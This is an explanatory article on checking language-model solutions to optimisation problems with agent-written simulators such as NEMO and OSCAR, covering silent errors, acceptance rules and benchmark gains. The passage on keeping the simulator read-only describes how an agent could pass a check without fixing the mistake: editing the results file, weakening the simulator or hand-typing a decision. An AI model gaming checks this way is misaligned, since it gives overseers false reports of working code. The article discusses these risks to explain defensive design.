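# Checking AI-proposed solutions to optimisation problems with a simulator written by a coding agent

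## How a written decision problem becomes a computed answer, and how the answer can be wrong

Automated optimisation modelling uses language models to turn a decision problem written in ordinary language into a mathematical problem that a computer can solve. Someone describes a delivery fleet or a staff rota and the rules that govern it, the language model writes the mathematics and the program, and specialised software computes a plan. The work belongs to operations research, which applies mathematics to planning problems such as scheduling and transport. The characteristic failure of automated modelling is a program that runs without errors but solves a slightly different problem from the one described. *NEMO* (Song, Vyas and colleagues, January 2026) describes one remedy, in which an AI agent writes a second program, a simulator, that checks each proposed plan against the rules and recalculates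 its cost.

### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose a shop needs at least 100 crates of fruit tomorrow. Warehouse A can send up to 70 crates at $4 each, and warehouse B can send up to 60 at $6 each. The manager wants the cheapest delivery and must choose x, the number of crates from A, and y, the number from B. A decision, or solution, gives a value to both, such as x = 50 and y = 50. A constraint is a rule that every acceptable decision must satisfy. Here the constraints are that x + y ≥ 100, x ≤ 70, y ≤ 60, and both x and y are whole, non-negative numbers. The objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise, in this case the cost 4x + 6y.

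A decision is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. It is optimal if it is feasible and at least as good as every other feasible decision. Taking 50 crates from each warehouse is feasible and costs $500. Taking 80 from A and 20 from B would cost $440, but it is infeasible because A cannot send 80. The optimal decision is to take all 70 crates available from A, the cheaper warehouse, and the remaining 30 from B, for a total of $460.

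The formulation is the mathematical statement of the variables, constraints and objective. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as finding the x that minimises f(x) subject to inequalities gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and equalities hⱼ(x) = 0, where x may stand for thousands of numbers. Problems of that size are not solved by hand but by a solver, a program such as Gurobi or COPT that searches for an optimal decision for the formulation it receives. Language models are poor substitutes for solvers. *OR for AI That Does OR* (Bu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the language model translates the business problem into mathematics and code, and the solver does the exact arithmetic and the search.

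An ordinary call to a language model returns only text. A coding agent is a language model that can also write, run, inspect and revise code in a closed workspace, so it can find and fix crashes before returning the program.

### From the description to the reported decision

The model first extracts a structured list of the variables, data, constraints and objective from the description. For the fruit delivery, the list would contain two whole-number variables, the prices 4 and 6, the limits 70 and 60, the requirement of 100 and the instruction to minimise. Under NEMO's extraction prompt, the model must include everything the text states and infer nothing further. The prompt also ranks the clues for deciding whether a quantity must be a whole number: explicit wording, then the unit in which the text quotes costs, then the name of the thing.

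The extraction becomes a formulation and then solver code, which declares the variables, adds the constraints and calls the solver. In NEMO, the extraction already contains the constraints as symbolic expressions, so extraction and formulation are nearly one step. The program then reports a decision, its objective value and a status such as "optimal", "infeasible" or "time limit".

Mistakes can enter at every step, and some are easy to notice. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats four outcomes as fatal: code that does not parse, code that crashes, an infeasible formulation (one that no decision can satisfy), and an unbounded formulation (one whose objective can improve without limit). Each provides evidence that can guide a repair. When a formulation is infeasible, for example, the system finds a smallest set of conflicting constraints and passes their names back to the language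 model.

The remaining mistakes are what Lian and colleagues call silent failures. Code fails silently when it runs without error and returns a decision that the solver accepts as feasible, although the constraints or objective in the code differ from those in the description. The fruit delivery has room for several:

| Mistake in the formulation | Decision returned | Reported cost | Standing in the real problem |
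|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 from A, 30 from B | $460 | Optimal |
| A's limit misread as 7 | None; status "infeasible" | None | Visible error |
| A's limit left out | 100 from A, 0 from B | $400 | Infeasible |
| A's limit misread as 50 | 50 from A, 50 from B | $500 | Feasible, $40 too dear |
| The two prices swapped | 40 from A, 60 from B | $480 | Feasible, really costs $520 |
| B's limit left out | 70 from A, 30 from B | $460 | Optimal |

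If 70 is misread as 7, the process stops because the two warehouses together can no longer supply 100 crates. Misreading it as 50 is the same kind of error, but it goes unnoticed. Whether an error is noticed depends on the other numbers in the problem and has little to do with how serious the error is.

There are real examples of errors at every step, starting with the written description. Song and colleagues found a benchmark problem about two products, X and Y, in which the difference between the units produced "should be at least 150". The reference answer, a cost of $3,230,000, is correct only if production of X must exceed production of Y by at least 150 units. If either product may be the larger, the minimum cost falls to $3,000,000. A solver will return an optimal decision under either reading.

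During extraction and formulation, the model may misstate a variable's type or how strict a rule is. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of treating a count as divisible, reversing the sign of an objective, and changing a requirement for "exactly two" of something to "at most two". All three errors can persist to the end of the process.

Solver code can then depart from a correct formulation, for instance by leaving out a family of constraints that the written mathematics includes. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap by using a logic solver to check whether the mathematics allows any decision that the code forbids, or the reverse, and whether the two rank decisions in the same order. Across 18,204 outputs from Qwen2.5 models, a family from 2024, the mathematics and the code matched in 43.2% of cases. Much of the shortfall was easy to see,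 because 32.9% of the outputs had no usable code. The test was conclusive for 9,772 pairs of mathematics and code, and it found a mismatch in 1,905 of them, about one in five. Even a match does not guarantee that the code fits the problem description, because the mathematics and the code can both omit the same requirement.

In the last step, a program reports the solver's result. It can read the result with the wrong index and assign a quantity to the wrong route. It can also leave out the solver's status, so that the best plan found before a time limit looks like a proven optimum.

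### What "optimal" refers to

The real problem has a set of feasible decisions F and a cost function f. The formulation has its own feasible set F′ and cost function f′. When a solver returns a decision x* with the status "optimal", it has established that x* lies in F′ and that f′(x*) ≤ f′(x) for every x in F′. The solver never had access to F or f, so its guarantee covers only the formulation. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) states that the solver's guarantee holds only if the formulation is correct.

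The same notation explains the table's rows. Leaving out a constraint makes F′ larger than F, so the returned decision may fall outside F, as it does when A's limit is missing. Tightening a constraint makes F′ smaller than F, so the returned decision is in F, but a better one may lie in the part of F that the formulation excludes. The missing limit on B does no harm here because the objective is right, F′ contains all of F, and the cheapest decision in F′ happens to lie in F. If B became the cheaper warehouse, the same program would order all 100 crates from B, which can send only 60.

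Bu and colleagues distinguish solution correctness, which means that the decision is feasible and optimal for the instance at hand, from formulation correctness, which means that the formulation is right for every instance that fits the description. The program without B's limit meets only the first standard. Most published accuracy figures measure only solution correctness, and only indirectly, by comparing the reported objective value with a reference value. Li, Guo and colleagues had operations-research experts examine 6,292 outputs from thirteen models and found that, for some models, up to 31.1% of the outputs with a matching value still contained a modelling error. Peran and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which a model reached the exact optimal value with only half of the required constraints.

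### How common silent errors are

Lian and colleagues tested models on 190 retail inventory problems, each with 10 to 30 interacting constraints on things like shelf life, storage space and delivery times. Without added checking, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a solver-feasible answer in 72.1% of cases and a correct objective value in 22.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 91.1% and 0.5%. They designed the problems to expose this gap between feasible and correct answers, and the models date from around the start of 2026. Newer coding agents do far better on at least some difficult problems. Bu and colleagues observed accuracy close to the 95–100% range from Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code with Fable 5.1 on five large-scale problems.

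Most accounts of what goes wrong include wrong or missing constraints. These made up 42% of NEMO's own modelling errors on IndustryOR, a benchmark of 100 industrial problems. In *FrontierOR* (2026), the benchmark of large-scale problems from which Bu and colleagues drew their five, constraint errors were the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1% of its labelled errors, while programming errors were the largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The experts who labelled outputs for OptArgus found errors in variables most often (1,126 outputs), followed by errors in code (675), constraints (571) and objectives (92). The studies use different problems and sort errors differently, so no single ranking holds across them, though objective errors seem to be rare.

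### From error messages to a second program

The modern line of work began with NL4Opt, a 2022 competition in which systems had to identify the variables, constraints and objective in a short text and then assemble the formulation. Two systems from 2024 set the pattern for later work. Chain-of-Experts passed a problem through a series of specialised language-model agents, then back through them for reflection. OptiMUS cycled between an agent that wrote the formulation, an agent that wrote the code, and an evaluator that ran the code and reported errors. According to Bu and colleagues, both systems based their revisions mainly on what happened when the code ran.

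That signal is easy to obtain and still useful. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, tested eleven Qwen models on 2,634 problems and found that revision guided by execution raised every model's average accuracy, by up to 49 percentage points over a single direct attempt. But feeding back the solver's error messages addresses only pure coding errors, which Peran and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 survey, put at 21–31% of failures. This kind of loop also tends to stop too early. *DSL or Code?* (2026), a case study at the supply-chain software company Kinaxis, describes a system called EXEOS that stops refining once the problem solves without errors or the attempts run out. A silent failure solves without errors on the first attempt, so EXEOS would stop there without correcting it.

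In May 2026, Xiu and colleagues surveyed nearly 180 publications and grouped the methods for validating what the models produce into feedback from external tools such as solvers, reflection by the model on its own work, and checking by separate agents. NEMO's simulator combines elements of the first and third, since a separate agent writes the check but ordinary code runs it. In October 2026, Bu and colleagues extended this design in OSCAR, which tests the simulator on decisions whose feasibility people already know.

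The proposer, or optimiser, is the component that produces decisions, usually the generated solver code. A validator is any component that judges proposed decisions without producing them, and a simulator is a validator written as ordinary code. It applies a decision, lists the constraints that the decision violates and recomputes the objective. For the fruit delivery, a few lines of code could add the two quantities and compare the sum with 100, compare each quantity with its warehouse's limit, then multiply each quantity by its price and add the results. If the proposer had left out A's limit and proposed 100 crates from A, the simulator would report that A was 30 crates over. If the proposer had swapped the prices, the simulator would compute $520 where the proposer had reported $480. These checks are reliable only if the simulator has the right rules and prices.

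Papers in this field often use the term "ground truth", which has two meanings. On a benchmark, it is the answer that the benchmark's makers supply, which can be wrong. Song and colleagues set aside 299 of 2,348 problems from nine benchmarks, 216 of them because of faulty reference solutions. Li and Hai (2026) point out in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that no such answer is available in actual use. "Ground truth" then means the simulator, which the system's designers have agreed to use as the reference. A language model wrote the simulator too, from the same description that the proposer was given.

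## How a coding agent is asked to build the simulator

To build NEMO's simulator, Song and colleagues give a coding agent the written description of the problem, D, and the extraction, P*. The agent writes the simulator as a small Python package. In their main experiments, the agent was OpenHands, an open platform for software agents, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3 made the extraction.

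### The description and the extraction

The extraction is a structured file with fixed headings for the decision variables, input data, objective, constraints, state variables and transition function. State variables describe the condition of a system as it changes, such as the stock left each evening, and the transition function is the rule that leads from one state to the next. For many textbook problems, these last two headings are empty. The file also includes the full text of the description, so the agent sees both the original wording and the language model's interpretation of it.

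Song and colleagues follow one problem through the whole system. The director of a charity must move food among six regions in a famine. The regions together hold 1,115 tons and need 1,080. The extraction has 30 decision variables, one for the tons shipped from each region to each other region, and a table of transport costs per ton. The constraints require that every region end up with at least the food it needs and that no shipment be negative.

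NEMO had produced five candidate extractions for this problem. It scored each by how closely its text resembled the others, giving the constraints 60% of the weight, and kept the top three, which scored 0.861, 0.860 and 0.857. Two of the three wrongly required each region to finish with exactly the amount it needed, which is impossible when there are 35 tons more than the regions need. The scores were nearly equal because replacing "at least" with "exactly" barely changes the text. A language model then compared the three with the description and picked the correct one, which happened to have the highest score.

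The choice matters for the simulator because the agent must represent the problem exactly as the extraction specifies it. An agent that followed either of the wrong extractions would have written a simulator that rejected every plan.

### The instructions

NEMO prompts the agent to define "a simulator (not an optimizer)". Given a concrete decision and the data, the program must check all constraints and report any violations. It may evaluate the objective only if every constraint holds. If the problem has a transition function, the program also applies it to update the state.

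The prompt then forbids the simulator from optimising, searching or inferring the best action, and from assuming that the decision it receives is optimal. A programmer could easily break the last rule by accident. In the fruit delivery, the cheapest plan always delivers exactly 100 crates, because any further crate adds to the cost. A programmer with the cheapest plan in mind might test whether the total equals 100. That test would reject a plan of 60 crates from A and 45 from B, which costs more than necessary but breaks none of the shop's rules.

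Song and colleagues write the simulator's output as a pair:

S(x) = (feasible(x), F_sim(x))

Here x is a list of numbers, one for each decision variable, so the food problem needs a list of 30. The first part of the output is 1 if x satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. The second part is the objective value that the simulator itself computes, or infinity if x is infeasible. When the problem is to minimise cost, infinity ranks an infeasible x below every feasible one. A problem that maximises profit would need minus infinity for the same reason.

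For an infeasible decision, the program also returns the name of each violated constraint and some details, which go back to the optimiser's agent for repair.

The prompt also fixes where the files go:

| Folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| simulator_code | The simulator, with separate files for models, constraints and objective |
| simulator_tests | Tests that the agent writes for its own simulator |
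| optimizer_code | Three versions of the solver program and a script that combines their answers |
| optimizer_tests | The optimiser's results and the code that checks them against the simulator |
| examples | Solved problems of a similar kind, for the optimiser's agent |

The optimiser's agent works from the same extraction, along with a ranked list of solvers and the solved examples. Its prompt marks the simulator's folders as immutable and forbids the agent to rely on the simulator while optimising. These rules guard against the agent weakening a check to make a failed solution pass, or building its solver program around the simulator's code and copying any mistake in it.

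The prompt calls the simulator "logically isolated". The isolation is only logical, because all the folders sit in one workspace, and a summary of the conference version of the paper by Song and colleagues describes agents importing each other's code directly from that workspace. The separation therefore depends on the agents following their instructions.

### Why checking code is easier to write

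In a lay summary for the same conference, Song and colleagues describe the simulator as a checker that works through the problem step by step. Such code is imperative, meaning it lists operations to carry out in order. Solver code, by contrast, is mostly declarative. It states relations that must hold among unknown quantities, and the solver finds values for them.

The difference is clearest in vehicle routing, which Bu and colleagues use as their example. Suppose a van holds up to 8 crates and sets out with 7. At stop P it drops 3 crates and collects 5, at stop Q it drops 4, and at stop R it collects 2. A simulator receives the stops in order and keeps a running total of the load. For the route P, Q, R, the van leaves P with 7 − 3 + 5 = 9 crates, so the simulator reports a violation there. For the route Q, P, R, the load is 3, then 5, then 7, which is always within capacity. The program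 is a loop with a subtraction, an addition and a comparison, and it follows the rule much as a dispatcher would explain it.

A solver does not know the order of the stops, since the order is what it has to find. The usual formulation introduces a variable y_ij for every pair of places, equal to 1 if the van drives straight from i to j and 0 otherwise, and a variable L_i for the load on leaving i. If q_j is the net change in load at stop j, the rule for each pair becomes

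L_j ≥ L_i + q_j − M(1 − y_ij), with every L_j at most 8.

When the van drives from i to j, the last term is zero and the inequality carries the load forward. Otherwise, the large constant M is supposed to keep the inequality from restricting the loads. Further constraints must ensure that the y variables describe a single trip that visits every stop.

A wrong value of M can cause a silent error. With M = 4, this formulation accepts the route Q, P, R. With M = 3, it forbids that route, because the inequality for driving from R to P still restricts the solution even though the van never makes that journey. The formulation is then over-restricted, meaning that it has a constraint tighter than the real rule. The simulator has no M, so it cannot contain this mistake.

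A second reason, according to Bu and colleagues, is that language models write ordinary code more reliably than code for a particular solver. A solver's programming interface has its own commands for declaring variables and adding constraints, and a model's training data contains far less of this code than of plain Python.

On OptiBench, a benchmark of 605 word problems, Song and colleagues found that 97% of simulators and 87% of optimisers were correct on the first attempt, according to the summary of the conference paper. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, only the optimiser would be wrong in about 12.6% of cases, and only the simulator in about 2.6%. When the two programs disagree, then, the error is nearly five times as likely to be in the optimiser, which supports NEMO's policy of revising the optimiser and leaving the simulator alone. The calculation is rough, since both programs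 come from the same extraction and their errors are probably related.

OptiBench draws its problems from textbooks and the example collections of open-source solvers, and the gap may well be different for problems from other sources. There is some evidence that checkers can be hard to write. Bu and colleagues cite *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026), in which a language model wrote checkers for constraint-programming problems that often rejected correct solutions. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, a weaker model sometimes used up its attempts without producing a simulator that passed their tests, and a stronger model had to take over.

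The advantage also depends on the kind of rule. The food problem has no route to follow or order to track. The simulator adds what arrives in a region, subtracts what leaves and compares the result with the region's need, and the solver code encodes the same sum as a constraint. On problems like this, much of the remaining difference between the simulator and the solver code is the solver's programming interface.

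### Checking a food plan by hand

NEMO's optimiser proposed five shipments for the food problem: 361 tons from Region 3 to Region 6, 32 tons from Region 4 to Region 1, and 444, 43 and 11 tons from Region 6 to Regions 2, 4 and 5. The simulator in Song and colleagues' example copies the list of current stocks, applies every shipment to it and then compares each region's stock with its need. The same work on paper gives this:

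| Region | Starts with | Receives | Sends | Ends with | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 32 | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| 2 | 32 | 444 | 0 | 476 | 476 |
| 3 | 398 | 0 | 361 | 37 | 2 |
| 4 | 224 | 43 | 32 | 235 | 235 |
| 5 | 210 | 11 | 0 | 221 | 221 |
| 6 | 209 | 361 | 498 | 72 | 72 |

Every region has enough, and the 35 spare tons stay in Region 3. No shipment is negative, which the simulator checks separately. Otherwise, a plan could reduce the bill by including a negative shipment, which would move food backwards.

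Since the plan is feasible, the simulator goes on to the cost. The five routes cost 6, 23, 11, 4 and 12 per ton, in the order above:

361 × 6 + 32 × 23 + 444 × 11 + 43 × 4 + 11 × 12 = 2,166 + 736 + 4,884 + 172 + 132 = 8,090

The optimiser had also reported 8,090, so the plan passed. The check does not show that no cheaper plan exists.

Region 4 starts 11 tons short, yet it sends 32 tons to Region 1, because food from Region 6 costs 33 per ton to send directly to Region 1 and only 4 + 23 = 27 through Region 4. The solver has to find this detour. The simulator only has to do the arithmetic for the plan it is given, which is equally easy however good the plan is.

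The plan in the table also depends on the order of shipments. Region 6 starts with 209 tons and sends out 498, which is possible only if food from Region 3 arrives before most of the outgoing shipments leave. The simulator ignores this order and checks only the final stocks. That is a reasonable reading of the written problem, which does not specify timing. But if the charity had to send every truck on the same morning, the plan would fail in practice and the simulator would still pass it.

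Now suppose that the shipment from Region 6 to Region 2 is 400 tons instead of 444. The transport bill falls by 44 × 11 = 484, to 7,606, but Region 2 ends with 32 + 400 = 432 tons, 44 short of the 476 it needs. The simulator reports that Region 2 violates the food requirement, with the details "Has 432.00 tons, needs 476". The reader has to work out the shortfall. The figure of 7,606 does not appear in the output, because the prompt allows the simulator to evaluate the objective only for feasible decisions. In the notation above, the result is (0, ∞).

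The comparison in this simulator is exact, with no tolerance for rounding, which can cause trouble because solvers often return values that are off by a tiny fraction. For example, one of NEMO's three solver programs for this problem reported a cost of 8,090.00000015. If a solver sent Region 2 a total of 443.9999999 tons, the simulator would count the region as short. But its message would round the stock to two decimal places and read "Has 476.00 tons, needs 476", so an agent trying to repair the optimiser would be unlikely to guess what was wrong.

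### Passing the decision to the simulator

To check a plan, the simulator must receive it in a form that it reads correctly. This could easily go wrong in the food example, where the simulator numbers the regions from 1 to 6 but the optimiser's results file numbers them from 0 to 5. The file therefore labels the shipment from Region 3 to Region 6 as "2,5", and some code must add 1 to each region number before the simulator reads the plan.

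The two numberings were already present in the extraction. It numbers the regions from 1 to 6 in the shipments x[i,j] but from 0 in the cost table, where entry [i][j] holds the cost from region i+1 to region j+1. Its formula for the total cost multiplies shipments by costs as if both used the same numbers. A program that copied the formula literally, with regions numbered from 1, would apply the wrong cost to the first shipment and soon crash when it tried to read a column that does not exist. The solver program that Song and colleagues print counts from 1, so the numbering must have changed again before the results reached the file.

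In the published run the translation worked, since the simulator found no violations and computed the same cost as the optimiser. Without the translation, the simulator would have treated the 361 tons as a shipment from Region 2 to Region 5, leaving Region 2 with −329 tons. It would also have reported that Region 5 had only 73 of the 221 tons it needed. This would have been a false rejection of a correct decision, based on food shortages that were not in the plan.

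Part of the misreading would not have caused an error. The shipment from Region 4 to Region 1 has the label "3,0", which would have been read as a shipment to Region 0, a region that doesn't exist. The simulator finds a region's place in the list by subtracting 1 from its number, which gives −1 here. In Python, position −1 means the last item in a list, so the program would have credited the 32 tons to Region 6.

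NEMO's prompt allows this kind of slip because it does not specify variable names, so the agent can give a shipment any suitable label. The prompt does specify the general layout of the optimiser's results, with places for the variables, the objective value, the status and some solver details.

In OSCAR, the format is one of the inputs. Bu and colleagues require a decision syntax, which specifies how to write down the decisions that the firm will carry out. For the van, the syntax could be a list of stops in order. It would leave out the variables y_ij and L_i, which exist only to help the solver. Two solver programs could then use quite different mathematics and still produce plans that the same simulator can read. OSCAR depends on this because it uses one simulator to compare the results of many formulations. The user has to do some extra preparation. On a few problems outside their main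 study, Bu and colleagues had to help build the simulator, mostly with the format of data.

OSCAR's simulator also has a separate verdict, MALFORMED, for a decision it cannot read. While building the simulator, OSCAR tests this verdict by taking a readable decision and emptying its fields one at a time, or replacing values with others of the wrong type, such as a word instead of a number. The simulator must return MALFORMED for each of these, but accept harmless changes such as an extra field it does not use. When a solver program later produces a malformed answer, OSCAR treats it as a coding error and sends it for repair without ranking it against other answers.

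A separate MALFORMED verdict helps the optimiser's agent look for the mistake in the right place. Suppose a label mismatch caused all the shipments in the food plan to go missing. NEMO's printed check would treat the plan as shipping nothing and report shortages in Regions 1, 2, 4 and 5. The agent would then look for a mistake in the food constraint, which is correct. A verdict of MALFORMED would lead it to check the labels instead.

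However, this verdict would not reliably detect the change in numbering. A region number that is off by 1 still has the right type, and its field is not empty. A range check would detect the 0 in "3,0", but if a plan did not use Region 1 and left out the routes with no shipments, every region number in it would be valid and the shift would go undetected. Using the regions' names in the syntax would avoid the problem.

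The data can cause a similar mismatch. Bu and colleagues want the simulator to contain the rules and take the data separately, so that one simulator can serve several instances of a problem. NEMO's food simulator reads the stocks and needs from its inputs, but its code fixes the number of regions at six. If the charity added a seventh region, the solver program would count seven from the data, while the simulator would still check only the first six. The simulator would then falsely accept a plan that left the seventh region with nothing.

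## What happens when the simulator rejects an answer

NEMO accepts an answer only if the simulator shows that the decision is feasible and computes the same objective value as the optimiser. If either test fails, the optimiser's coding agent receives the simulator's results, revises the solver program and runs it again.

### The acceptance rule

Song and colleagues write the rule as a function V, which equals 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one:

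V(x) = 1 if feasible(x) = 1 and |F_sim(x) − F_opt(x)| ≤ δ; otherwise V(x) = 0

F_opt(x) is the objective value that the optimiser reports for x, which NEMO compares with the simulator's F_sim(x). The tolerance, δ, allows for rounding:

δ = atol + rtol · |F_opt(x)|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount, while the relative tolerance, rtol, is proportional to the objective. NEMO uses atol = 10⁻⁹ and rtol = 10⁻⁶ when it compares the results of different solver programs. With those values, two costs of around 8,090 for the food plan could differ by about 0.008 and still count as equal. The prompt for the simulator's check gives a single tolerance of 0.0001. Either tolerance would be large enough to cover the stray 0.00000015 in one solver program's cost for the food plan.

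The feasibility test catches any decision that breaks a rule, such as the order for 100 crates from warehouse A. The cost comparison catches mistakes in the objective that still lead to a feasible decision, such as the swapped prices that made the fruit program report $480 for a $520 plan.

The cost comparison can also reject a correct plan that comes with a wrong cost. Suppose the shop pays a fixed booking fee of $50 and the solver program leaves it out. The fee doesn't affect which plan is cheapest, so the program still orders 70 crates from A and 30 from B, but it reports $460 instead of $510. The repair then corrects the reported cost without changing the plan.

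The cost comparison would be enough by itself, because the simulator gives every infeasible decision an infinite cost. But keeping the tests separate shows the agent whether to look for a mistake in the constraints or in the objective.

An answer can pass both tests even when the formulation is wrong. With A's limit misread as 50, the plan of 50 crates from each warehouse is feasible and does cost $500, so NEMO accepts it. Swapped prices would also go unnoticed if B could send only 50 crates, because the plan would again be 50 from each warehouse, which costs $500 whichever way round the prices are.

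### From rejection to repair

NEMO writes three solver programs for each problem, but the simulator checks only one decision. To choose it, a script first takes the status that most of the programs return, such as "optimal". It then groups the objective values that agree within the tolerance, takes the median of the largest group, and uses the decision from a program that produced that median. This vote can remove a mistake that only one program makes. If two programs make the same mistake, the vote selects their wrong answer, which then goes to the simulator.

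Following the validation prompt, the coding agent loads this result and checks it with the simulator. If the answer passes, the agent stops. If it fails, the agent finds the files responsible, changes the code, runs the optimiser again and repeats the check, for at most three iterations. It also records the violated constraints, the two objective values and the difference between them, along with the problems it found and the changes it made in each iteration.

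The simulator computes the objective only for feasible decisions, so a broken constraint can hide a mistake in the objective. Suppose the fruit program has swapped the prices and also left out B's limit of 60:

| Check | Decision | Cost from the optimiser | Findings of the simulator | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 from A, 100 from B | $400 | B is 40 crates over its limit | Add B's limit |
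| Second | 40 from A, 60 from B | $480 | Feasible, but costs $520 | Correct the prices |
| Third | 70 from A, 30 from B | $460 | Feasible, costs $460 | None |

The agent needs two repairs even if it fixes each mistake on the first attempt. It could therefore use up the three iterations on a program with several mistakes while still making progress.

The agent's prompt also includes an instruction to flag any "optimal" solution in which every variable is zero. In the food problem, shipping nothing costs nothing, so a solver program that omits the food requirement would return that plan. The simulator would reject it because four regions would not have enough food. The flag is more useful when the simulator omits the same requirement. It can only be a warning, since shipping nothing would be correct if every region already had enough.

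Sometimes the solver returns no decision to check, as when the fruit program misreads A's limit as 7. In this case, Bu and colleagues' OSCAR skips the simulator and sends the solver's status to the next revision as a possible sign that the formulation has too many constraints or ones that are too tight.

### Why the agent may change only the optimiser

The simulator stays read-only during the loop. The prompt also forbids the agent from making up a solution or editing the results file by hand, and requires it to run the real solver program after each change.

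Without these rules, an agent could pass the check without fixing the mistake. When the prices are swapped, for example, it could open the results file and change the reported cost from $480 to $520. The two costs would then match, and NEMO would accept a plan that costs $60 more than the best one. The agent could get the same result by weakening the simulator.

Editing the decision itself can look more like a real repair, but it leaves the solver program wrong, and the program would make the same mistake with the next day's data. For the fruit delivery, an agent could easily work out the right quantities and type them in. On a problem with thousands of variables, though, a handmade plan might satisfy every rule and still be far from the cheapest, while still being labelled "optimal" in the results file.

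These rules also depend on the agent following its instructions. However, Song and colleagues record everything the agent does while debugging, so a person can check afterwards whether it changed a file it should have left alone.

Keeping the simulator fixed also has a drawback, because the loop treats every disagreement as an error in the optimiser. Suppose the solver program is correct but the simulator wrongly sets A's limit at 50. The program proposes 70 crates from A, and the simulator reports that A is 20 over. If the agent trusts this report, it will add a limit of 50 to the solver program, which will then order 50 crates from each warehouse and pass. The new plan costs $40 more than the original, which was the best one. This policy makes sense only if the simulator is right more often than the optimiser, as it was on OptiBench.

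Another design, described in *OptiLoop* (2026), separates small code repairs from changes to the mathematics. The system can accept the result, patch the code or write a new formulation. A patch fixes local faults, such as a missing field or data attached to the wrong parameter, and the system keeps it small to avoid introducing new errors. If the formulation is wrong, a language model revises it using the original description and the evidence against the current version, and the system generates new solver code from the revision. A fixed rule prevents the system from accepting a result when there is evidence of a serious failure.

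NEMO's agent decides how much of the solver program to change, but the loop never revises the extraction. The agent can still notice a misread rule, because the extraction includes the full text of the problem. But it has little reason to look for one if the simulator contains the same misreading and accepts the answer.

### How much the loop helped NEMO

Song and colleagues measured the simulator's contribution by running a basic version of NEMO with and without it. This version had no library of solved examples, no voting between extractions and only one solver program. They tested it on OptMATH-Bench (long problems with complicated constraints), BWOR (business problems from textbooks) and IndustryOR. Separately, they counted how often the loop had to repair an answer and how often the final answer was correct.

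| Benchmark | Problems | Accuracy without simulator | Accuracy with simulator | Answers sent for repair | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptMATH-Bench | 166 | 59.6% | 63.2% | 8 | 5 |
| BWOR | 82 | 71.9% | 75.6% | 2 | 2 |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 5 | 4 |

The gains are small, at six more correct answers on OptMATH-Bench, three on BWOR and none on IndustryOR. Each figure comes from a single run, and a coding agent can write different programs for the same problem, so a gain of three problems could easily be chance. Song and colleagues give no error bars because repeated runs would have cost too much. They argue that NEMO's lead over earlier systems, which reaches 20 percentage points, is too large to be random variation, but that argument doesn't apply to the gains here, which are all below four points.

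The reported gains are also larger after faulty problems are removed from the benchmarks. On OptMATH-Bench, for example, the larger gain is not separate evidence that the simulator helps, because the number of correct answers rises from 99 to 105 with or without the faulty problems. Removing them reduces the total from 166 problems to 122, so the same answers give an increase in accuracy from 81.1% to 86.0%.

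On OptMATH-Bench, the full system reached 65.7%, and the simulator accounts for more than half of the improvement over the basic version without a simulator. On IndustryOR, the whole improvement, from 60% to 63%, came from the solved examples and the voting between extractions.

The loop sent back 15 of the 348 answers, about 4%, and 11 of those 15 ended up correct. Song and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that most first answers were good, though the rate doesn't count wrong answers that the simulator accepted. On IndustryOR, four answers were correct after repair, yet adding the simulator left accuracy unchanged. The repair counts may come from the full system and the accuracy figures from the basic one, or random variation between runs may have cancelled out the gain. Some of the rejected answers may also have been correct to begin with.

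The full system takes 5 to 10 minutes per problem, including writing, running and repairing the programs. That is acceptable for a program that a firm will use every day for a year, but slow for someone with many different one-off problems.

The models in these experiments, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from the first half of 2025 and are far behind current ones. When Song and colleagues later replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the full system's accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points on the same benchmarks, about as much as it had risen from adding the simulator.

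The simulator still helped with a better model, at least on BWOR. According to a summary of the conference paper by Song and colleagues, removing the simulator from the full system with Claude 4.5 Sonnet lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 80.5%, a loss of five problems out of 82. The summary also reports that adding the simulator to the basic version raised accuracy on two more benchmarks, from 50.9% to 54.2% on MAMO-Complex and from 76.0% to 77.5% on NLP4LP. These gains are again small, but the simulator did not lower accuracy on any of the five benchmarks.

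It is less clear how much a separate repair loop would add to the best agents of late 2026. Bu and colleagues tested two, Codex and Claude Code, with only the description and the data and without a simulator from OSCAR. Each solved every problem in all five attempts. But such agents can write and run their own checks before they answer, so their success does not mean that checking is unnecessary.

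### Whether an explanation helps the repair

A validator could return only "infeasible" and leave the agent to find the mistake. In preliminary tests for OSCAR, Bu and colleagues measured the effect of adding the simulator's explanation to that verdict. In OSCAR, one language model, the Reviewer, diagnoses the mistake and gives advice, and a second, the Coder, rewrites the formulation and its code.

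In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3.5-Flash, reviewed 24 broken formulations from the paper's own runs, each of them twice. Both times, the model was given the problem description, the code and the fact that the decision was infeasible, and one time it was also given the simulator's explanation. It found the true defect in 21 of the 24 cases with the explanation and in 11 without it.

One experiment tested whether better diagnosis led to better repairs. Each run put the same hard formulation through two rounds of review and repair, with 50 runs given the explanation and 50 not. The final formulation was correct in 9 runs (18%) with the explanation and 2 runs (4%) without it.

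These tests are very narrow. All 24 formulations came from one instance of one problem, one small model did the reviewing, and the repair test used only one formulation. The results make it plausible that explanations help, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for other problems or stronger models.

OSCAR also checks a simulator's explanations before using it. A separate language model, which cannot see the simulator's code, scores each message on whether a reader could tell which rule the decision broke, where, and by how much. If the average score is too low, this model suggests better wording. The simulator's writer may then change the wording but not the verdicts. NEMO's message about the shortage in Region 2 would probably score well.

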